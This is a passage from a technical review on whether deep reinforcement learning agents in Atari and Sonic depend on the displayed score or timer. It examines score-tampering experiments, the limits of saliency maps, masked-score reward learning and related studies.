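Tosch and colleagues found signs that agents do memorise Amidar. The game's enemies appear to move in fixed loops, and the researchers replaced these loops with other movement rules. In one test, they also started the enemies close to the player and disabled the jump that lets the player get past them. The agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops it had trained on. The researchers suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

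To test whether the score guides the route, Atrey and colleagues changed it in four ways:

- Reset: the score returns to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- Random: a new number from 1 to 200 replaces the score every 5 to 20 steps.
- Frozen: the display shows one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- Countdown: the score starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step.

Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each change, measuring the first 1,000 steps of each run, and compared the results with normal play. The accumulated reward differed from normal under all four changes, typically because the agent died early. The resets and random numbers, which made the display jump around, harmed performance most. They plot the losses as curves without printing totals, so the order of the effects is clearer than their size.

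The score's saliency over time stayed close to normal under every change to the displayed number. Atrey and colleagues averaged saliency over a 25-by-15-pixel box and found similar trends in maps based on object masking, blurring and gradients. They conclude that saliency does not determine how an agent behaves, and that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

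Masking and blurring compare the network's output with and without legible digits, so they can produce similar saliency maps for two numbers that affect the agent differently. Suppose a displayed 20 adds 0.5 to the output for moving left, and a displayed 180 adds 0.5 to the output for moving right. Removing either number changes the outputs by the same total amount, so the two maps would be equally bright even though the numbers would push the agent in opposite directions.

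Saliency was also a poor guide to how the agent treats enemies. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its object saliency, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter to them when they watched the game. When they moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.063 to 0.039.

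### What the losses imply about the hypotheses

The lower reward is evidence that the digits can affect this agent's moves, because an effect on the critic alone would not have changed the reward. The predictions in the earlier table are about value estimates, which Atrey and colleagues do not report for the changed displays, so their results test the hypotheses only indirectly.

The agent's play hardly tests whether the displayed score acts as a reward signal. If the critic treated a high number as good, its estimate should fall as the number counts down, but the agent could still play normally.

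Freezing the displayed score is the best test of whether the agent uses it as a clock. If the display were stuck at 120, an agent that relied on the score to find its place on the route would keep choosing moves suited to the moment when it normally has 120 points, and these would soon be the wrong moves. If freezing the score did no harm, that would be strong evidence that the policy is not a lookup table from scores to moves, although the critic might still use the score as a clock. In the experiment, the frozen number did less harm than the jumping ones but still changed the reward, which weakens the lookup-table hypothesis without ruling it out.

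Randomly changing numbers do more harm than a frozen number, which also counts against the idea that the agent simply looks up its next move from the digits. Suppose the true score climbs steadily from 0 to 200 during a run. A number frozen at a random value in that range is wrong by 67 points on average, and so is a number that keeps changing at random within it, so the two displays should mislead such an agent about equally. The difference in harm suggests that the changes themselves matter, apart from how wrong the number is.

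Unfamiliar screens might disturb the network even if it makes no use of the number. If an agent has memorised a route, one wrong turn can put it out of step with the enemies. Suppose 2 per cent of wrong numbers happen to cause a fatal move. A run with one frozen number would then fail for this reason 2 per cent of the time. A run with a new random number every 12.5 steps would show 80 numbers in 1,000 steps and have a 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 per cent, chance of failing. Accidental disturbance could therefore explain why random numbers do much more harm than a frozen one.

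Unfamiliarity does not explain the other two changes as easily. The countdown shows a new number at every step and begins with four digits, which the agent may rarely or never have seen in training. The resets keep the display at low numbers that the agent knows from the start of every game. If unfamiliarity were the whole cause, the countdown should do the most harm and the resets should be fairly mild, but the resets did more harm than the countdown. A lookup table fits this result better, since a display near zero would keep prompting the agent's opening moves.

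The countdown result is hard to interpret because Atrey and colleagues do not specify what happens after the display reaches zero. If each step subtracts a new random amount from 1 to 20, the average is 10.5, and the display reaches zero after about 286 steps. If the number then stays at zero, the display is frozen for the remaining steps, roughly 700, which could explain why the countdown was less harmful than the jumping numbers.

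Two further changes would help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could show the true score with a delay of 50 steps. The digits would rise in their usual order and nearly fit the state of the maze, but a lookup table would supply moves that were 50 steps out of date. The experimenter could also leave the score alone and draw changing digits in an empty corner of the screen. The agent would still have the correct score, so any loss of reward would come from the unfamiliar pixels.

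### Counting reward and averaging over dead agents

Overwriting the score makes it harder to measure reward, because an Atari agent's reward is normally the change in the score. The paper does not explain how Atrey and colleagues separated the points the agent won from their own edits. Two simple mistakes would have left clear traces:

- If they had counted every change in the score, the countdown would have cost the agent about 10 points at each step and would have looked far worse than the other changes.
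- If they had counted only the increases, each new random number would have added about 33 points on average. Over a full run that comes to more than 2,600 points, so the random display would have seemed to help.

The reported pattern fits neither mistake. Miscounted points also would not explain the early deaths, so at least part of the drop in score is probably real.

Early deaths also affect the saliency curves. When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues kept its reward at the last total and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps. If 10 of the 50 runs have ended by a given step, the average saliency is 80 per cent of its level in the runs that continue. Yet the curves stayed close to those of normal play. Either the changes caused few additional deaths within 1,000 steps, or the digits became more salient in the runs that continued. Averaging over only the surviving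 agents would distinguish between these explanations.

Atrey and colleagues then tested whether a larger change in saliency went with a larger change in reward. For each type of change, they calculated the correlation r between the differences in saliency and reward from normal play. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two were unrelated.

| Change to the score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
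|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸) | −0.10 (0.0015) | not reported |
| Random | 0.142 (7.0 × 10⁻⁶) | −0.02 (0.49) | 0.281 (1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹) |
| Frozen | 0.041 (0.20) | −0.02 (0.44) | 0.286 (2.5 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| Countdown | 0.119 (0.00015) | −0.09 (0.0067) | 0.261 (5.3 × 10⁻¹⁷) |

Three of the four p-values that Atrey and colleagues report for the object-masking correlations are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only the one for the frozen number is above it. In their main text, they mistakenly describe the correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes. They are right that the correlations are weak, since even the largest accounts for only 7.5 per cent of the variation.

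The p-values are also unreliable. They match the standard formula for 1,000 independent measurements, which suggests that they were calculated from one measurement per time step. But measurements at successive steps are far from independent, since the accumulated reward at step 501 is almost the same as at step 500. With 50 independent measurements, a correlation of 0.274 would have a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 10⁻¹⁸.

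Setting the saliency of dead agents to zero could also produce a correlation by itself. After an early death, the agent's reward falls further behind normal play and its saliency drops to zero, so both differences from normal play become negative. This raises the correlation even if the digits are equally salient in every living agent. It could explain some of the positive correlations, but not the slightly negative ones with blurring.

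The Amidar results also appear to come from a single trained agent. If so, the 50 runs show how much one network's play varies, but not how much networks differ from one another. In the custom Pong experiment described earlier, separately trained A2C agents responded quite differently to the displayed scores. Another Amidar agent might ignore the score, or play worst when the number is frozen.

### Altered games and Q-networks

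The Amidar study doesn't establish that a DQN would respond the same way. The Breakout recolouring test included DQNs and found no measurable loss of reward, but it changed the brightness of the display, not the number.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested Q-networks on a much wider range of altered games. Their HackAtari suite changes the original games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. It contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. None of the examples they use to introduce the suite alters the score.

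They evaluated DQN and two of its variants, C51 and i-DQN, along with the actor-critic methods PPO and IMPALA and several agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw picture. The main comparison covered 17 games and about 30 variations, with three trained agents per algorithm and 30 episodes for each agent. Most of the variations should make a game easier or leave it about as hard. In Freeway, for example, the cars stop moving, so the chicken can cross safely. Every type of agent still scored lower overall on the altered games. The researchers also tested 128 people on 15 games and report that people adapted far better than the agents.

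If Q-networks often play worse after changes that ought to be harmless, a fall in reward after the displayed score is changed is not enough to show that the network was using the number. The experimenter also has to measure the fall in reward after an equally large change to something irrelevant.

HackAtari can also reveal a dependence that saliency maps miss. In Pong, PPO agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball, because the opponent normally moves with it. According to Blüml and colleagues, saliency maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents follow all three. One HackAtari variation removes the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball by holding the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. A score display is likewise correlated with other parts of the game, and a network may rely on it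 as a substitute for them.

How useful the score is as a substitute should depend on how the agent trains. Blüml and colleagues used a version of ALE that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. This makes a memorised route hard to follow, so the same score no longer comes with the same arrangement of player and enemies. If the Amidar agent did use the score as a lookup table, an agent trained with these random repeats should depend on the score less.

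Overwriting the score in memory is a poor way to test the effect of the displayed score in ALE, because it also changes the reward and, in Breakout, can make the game draw a new wall. Painting different digits onto the image avoids both problems.

An experimenter could paint several different scores onto the same frame and check whether the differences between a DQN's Q-values for the available actions change, since only those differences affect play. An experimenter cannot separate the digits' direct effect from its later consequences in the Amidar runs, because a single different move puts the agent in another part of the maze, facing enemies in different positions.

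## Training and testing with the score hidden

Hiding the score display from a network that trained with it tests whether the network's output depends on the digits. Training a new network with the display hidden tests whether a network learns worse without them. A trained network's output can depend on the digits even if a network could learn just as well without them.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple linear agent that receives the same information from two sources. The agent can take a share α from one source and 1 − α from the other, and every value of α works equally well during training.

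The same can happen with Breakout's wall and score. Suppose a linear model has to estimate how many bricks are gone, and every brick is worth one point. The wall gives the number x, the digits give the number z, and the model's estimate is

αx + (1 − α)z.

In training, x and z are always equal, so the estimate is right for any α. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest weights, which here is α = 0.5. If 40 bricks are gone and the experimenter covers the digits, so that z = 0, the estimate drops from 40 to 20. A model trained without the digits learns α = 1 and correctly outputs 40, so the task doesn't require the digits that the first model relies on.

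The split also depends on the size of each input. If the model received the digits as a number three times as large, their share would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A DQN isn't linear, but a bright display in a fixed place could gain influence in a similar way.

The score digits might instead give a network a rough value estimate early in training and stop mattering once it can estimate value from the rest of the screen. In that case, training without the digits would take longer, but hiding them from the trained network would change nothing.

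### Comparisons with and without the display

The Amidar experiment and the recolouring test in Breakout both changed the display after training, so they provide evidence about whether a trained network relies on it. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues suggested training a DQN without the score pixels, which would test whether it needs the display. There seems to be no published comparison of DQNs trained with and without the display, though an appendix or a thesis could easily contain one that has gone unnoticed.

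Testing whether a trained network relies on the score display would take less computation than training one with the score hidden. To compare saliency methods, Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, deleted the pixels that saliency maps ranked highest from the input to a double DQN trained on Breakout and measured how quickly play got worse. The same procedure would test reliance on the digits if only the score display were deleted.

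The closest test of whether agents need the on-screen score used PPO instead of DQN. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained agents for 10 million steps on Breakout and Seaquest, with the score shown or removed. Some agents received the true reward from the emulator, while others received the output of a reward model, a separate network that had learned to predict the reward from the screen.

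| Game | Reward in training | Return, score shown | Return, score hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Breakout | Learned | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest | True | 1,746.0 | 934.0 | −47% |
| Seaquest | Learned | 712.0 | 540.0 | −24% |

The agents with the true reward provide the cleaner comparison, because hiding the score display did not change their reward. They did much worse with the score hidden in both games. If the difference is real, the displayed score helps PPO learn.

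Michaud and colleagues report no error bars and don't mention repeated runs. If separately trained Breakout agents varied with a standard deviation of 60 points, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 85, and a gap of 102 points would not be unusual. They also don't say whether they removed the lives counter, which shares a row with the score in Breakout.

If hiding the score does hurt performance in Breakout, it would be hard to attribute the loss to missing information. An average of 360 points is less than one full wall is worth, and on the first wall the missing bricks already show how many points have been scored. The digits could still have made it easier for the critic to estimate value, and a better critic trains a better actor. A DQN could benefit in the same way because it has to learn the same kind of value, but the PPO result doesn't establish that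 it does.

### What the digits give a reward model

Several other teams have trained agents without the score display because they wanted to know whether a network could learn the reward from human judgements or demonstrations, and the digits would have made learning it too easy.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and asked which was better. A reward model gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward. If these add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the model's predicted probability that the person will choose the first is

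exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the predicted rewards total 3 for one clip and 1 for the other, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first is 0.88. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the choices people made. The agent then learns to play from the predicted rewards and never receives the true ones. In many runs, a program replaced the people and always chose the clip with more true reward.

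The reward model's input is a stack of four pictures, so it could detect that the agent had just scored by comparing the score area in the newest picture with the same area in the one before. It could therefore match the program's choices without detecting balls, bricks or enemies. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area in all seven of their games because a network could in theory use it to infer the reward trivially. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and what they call the speedometer in Enduro. The agent, an A2C network, received the same pictures as the reward model.

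Michaud and colleagues found that reward models relied on the score display in one of the two games they studied. They trained the models with the score visible, directly on the true reward, which was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise. Blurring the score display changed the predicted reward most consistently in Seaquest, while blurring the ball did so in Breakout. To test reliance directly, they then removed the score from the trained models' input. The Seaquest predictions became much noisier, but the Breakout predictions still rose to 1 at the right moments.

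Seaquest shows the new score on the screen that comes with the reward, so a reward model only needs to detect that some pixels have changed. Breakout updates the score one step later, which is too late to help the model.

The score display shows a reward model its answer directly but gives a Q-network only indirect evidence about later rewards. Suppose a torpedo hits an enemy in Seaquest and the display goes from 200 to 220. The reward model receives the stack of pictures from after the hit, which shows the change, and has to output the reward for that hit. The Q-network has to predict the same reward from the stack before the hit, when every picture still shows 200.

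The display could become a real reward signal for a Q-network if the reward model responded to the current score. Suppose the model gave a reward of 0.01 per step for every point on the display. An agent with 100 points would then receive at least 1 per step until the game ended. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of up to 100. A Q-network trained on this reward should give higher values to screens with higher scores, and those higher values would be correct. The emulator's reward, however, counts each point only once.

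### Learned rewards from ranked games

The reward network in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) could realistically have learned a reward based on the level of the displayed score. The paper's method, T-REX, starts with 12 recordings of play ranked from worst to best. It trains the network to give excerpts from better recordings a higher total reward than excerpts from worse ones. In most games, the excerpt from the better recording also started no earlier than the other, so its displayed score would usually be higher. A network could therefore get most of the rankings right by assigning more reward to screens with higher scores.

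Brown and colleagues covered the score and the remaining lives so that the reward network couldn't learn shortcuts such as counting the score's digits. They also hid the sector number and enemy count in Beam Rider, the diver count and oxygen meter in Seaquest, and, in Enduro, the lower half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race. They describe these masks for the reward network, and it is unclear whether the PPO agent also played with them.

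Their saliency maps show that the reward networks responded to other signs of progress. In Breakout, the network predicted the highest reward for a screen with many bricks missing and the lowest for a screen with an intact wall, and it responded mainly to the bricks. In Enduro, the upper half of the dashboard stayed visible, and the network responded to the odometer. Hiding one tally may therefore shift a network's response to another. If an experiment hid only Enduro's meter of cars left to pass, a DQN could still use the odometer.

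### A deep Q-network that never received the score

The most relevant of these experiments is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), because its agent is a deep Q-network. The agent is trained with DQfD, which starts with recorded human play and then continues with Q-learning. The network has a two-stream dueling architecture and uses double Q-learning. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score to keep the reward from being inferred from it, and gave the altered images to both the agent and the reward model.

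The table compares the scores of agents trained on learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained the A2C agent, and Brown and colleagues trained the PPO agent. Ibarz and colleagues trained one version of their Q-network without demonstrations (DQN) and one with them (DQfD). The last column shows an earlier DQfD agent that received the true reward and presumably saw the score on screen.

| Game | A2C | DQN | DQfD | PPO | DQfD, true reward |
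|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 3,336 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 221 | 310 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 587 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | −2 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 32,346 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 747 | 12,400 |

The DQN and DQfD columns show that a Q-network can learn several games with the score hidden. Both versions nearly reached the maximum of 21 in Pong. In Enduro, if each car passed is worth a point, 1,600 points corresponds to five completed days and part of a sixth. If the black area covered the meter, as its purpose suggests, the network met those daily targets with the number of cars left hidden. That is plausible, since an agent that always passes as many cars as it can will usually meet the target.

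The gaps between the DQfD columns can't measure how much seeing the score helps, because the two agents also trained on different rewards. The Seaquest agent with the learned reward never learned to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to another change, the removal of the signal that an episode has ended. They replaced it with a penalty too small to outweigh the reward for the enemies the submarine could shoot by staying down.

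The Pong result is also weaker because episodes did not end when a game did. In ordinary Pong, the score predicts value because the rewards stop at 21 points. Ibarz and colleagues let each game run straight into the next, and in Pong they added no penalty between games. The agent could keep earning points after a game ended, so the state value hardly depended on the score. This is partly why their agent could do without the digits.

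Ibarz and colleagues also found by accident how sensitive their network was to this part of the screen. When the black area in the recorded human games was slightly misaligned with the one in the agent's own games, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

The misaligned edge probably marked which frames came from a human. On those frames, DQfD pushes the Q-value of the human's action above the others by a set margin. The network could have learned to prefer the human's moves only when the edge was where it appeared in the human's frames, which never happened in the network's own games. The accident shows that a Q-network can fail because of a few pixels near the score without using the score itself.

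### Score and opponent hidden together

In the masked Pong experiment by Li and colleagues, a strong demonstrator played with the full screen, while the ordinary DQNs' input left out the score and the opponent. The DQNs' average game scores ranged from −20.8 to −20.4, about the same as a random player's −20.7.

Another Q-network won at Pong with the same mask. Li and colleagues trained this network, Causal-DQN, on the demonstrator's games. It had the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN and never received the masked areas, yet it averaged 21.0, slightly above the demonstrator's 20.8. It learned to place the ball in the corners, where the game's built-in opponent can't return it. A network can therefore play Pong well without seeing the score or the opponent's position.

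Causal-DQN differs from DQN in its training targets. For the action the demonstrator took, the target is the usual reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For every other action, the target is the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the lowest-valued next state in a random sample. In Pong, the lowest reward is −1. If the lowest sampled value is −1.2, the target for an action not taken is −1 + 0.99 × (−1.2) ≈ −2.19.

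These pessimistic targets push the network towards the demonstrator's moves and make its outputs lower bounds on the return instead of ordinary Q-values. The result is good evidence about what information is needed to choose moves, but it doesn't show that a network could estimate the state value accurately without the score.

The ordinary DQNs may have failed more because of short training than because of the mask. All agents trained for a million steps, and Li and colleagues note that a DQN learning directly from the masked game usually starts to improve after about three million. Their main comparison also lacks a DQN trained for a million steps on the full screen, so it does not show how much the mask slowed learning.

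To isolate the effect of the score digits, an experimenter would need to train four groups of DQNs: one with the full screen, one without the score, one without the opponent, and one without either. If the digits matter by themselves, the second group should do worse than the first. Li and colleagues trained only the fourth group.

They made a similar change to Boxing, where the score decides the winner. The boxer with more points when time runs out wins, and a boxer who reaches 100 points wins at once. The mask covered the score and the remaining time, along with the outer part of the arena and its right half. Over five training runs, the average returns were:

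| Agent | Boxing return |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator, full screen | 89.0 |
| Causal-DQN | 71.5 |
| Random play | 0.1 |
| DQN, trained on the masked game | −0.6 |
| DQN with memory, trained on the demonstrator's games | −6.9 |
| DQN, trained on the demonstrator's games | −9.8 |

Causal-DQN stayed on the left side of the arena and boxed defensively. It won comfortably without seeing the score or the time, but scored 17.5 points less than the demonstrator. Half of the arena was also hidden, which could easily explain the gap.

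Boxing is also a weaker test than its rules suggest, because the agents' return counts points rather than wins. A boxer who cares only about winning needs to know the score, since it should take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. With a return that counts points, a punch is worth the same to a boxer who is 30 points ahead as to one who is 30 behind. The score then matters mainly when someone is close to 100, and the remaining time matters mainly near the end.

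Causal-DQN scored higher than the demonstrator in seven of the 12 games tested, even though it received less of the screen. Citing Song and colleagues, Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant details. The different learning methods could also explain the advantage.

### Covering the timer in Sonic

The nearest test of the score as a clock comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, a Sega Genesis game in which the player runs through levels from left to right. Song and colleagues trained policies instead of the Q-networks used in the Atari experiments. The agents learned on 47 levels and then played 11 new ones. According to the benchmark paper *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), an agent's total reward at any moment is proportional to its horizontal distance from the start, apart from a bonus for completing the level.

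Sonic shows a timer and the score in the upper left corner. The timer keeps running whether or not the agent makes progress, so it tracks elapsed time better than a score does. For an agent that repeats the same route, it also indicates how far the agent has come. Song and colleagues made saliency maps using the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The maps highlighted this panel, along with clouds and other parts of the background that move as the player advances.

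They then trained an agent that received only the panel. It reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the threshold at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. Since it couldn't detect obstacles or enemies, it must have learned moves that worked at particular panel readings, or moves that worked almost anywhere. This is close to the lookup table that Atrey and colleagues suspected in Amidar. An agent can therefore learn from such a display alone, but one that receives the whole screen may use the panel much less.

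In a third experiment, Song and colleagues covered the panel with a black rectangle throughout training and measured play on the new levels.

| Network | Panel visible | Panel covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN, the 2015 DQN's convolutional design | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA, another convolutional network | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

The standard deviation between runs was 40, but Song and colleagues don't give the number of runs alongside these results. With three runs per group, for example, the standard error of each difference would be about 33, and both gains would be larger than chance would usually produce.

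The agents evidently didn't need the panel on new levels and played slightly better without it, probably because a jump that works at 20 seconds in one level may be useless at 20 seconds in another. Covering the panel closed only 2 to 3 per cent of the gap between 5,000 on the training levels and about 1,100 on the new ones, so the agents must have overfitted mostly to other things.

An Atari DQN usually plays the same game in training and testing, so relying on a clock would lower its test score much less than in the Sonic experiments. Hiding the display might lower its score if it had memorised a route. The Sonic experiments also do not show whether the timer or the score in the panel mattered, and Song and colleagues report no value estimates for them.

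Boxing would allow a more direct test on a Q-network, because its screen shows both the score and the remaining time. An experimenter could change the displayed time while leaving the score and the boxers unchanged, then do the reverse. With γ = 0.99, a network that uses the time correctly should respond strongly when the displayed time switches between the equivalent of 20 and 100 remaining decisions, and hardly at all when it switches between 1,000 and 2,000.
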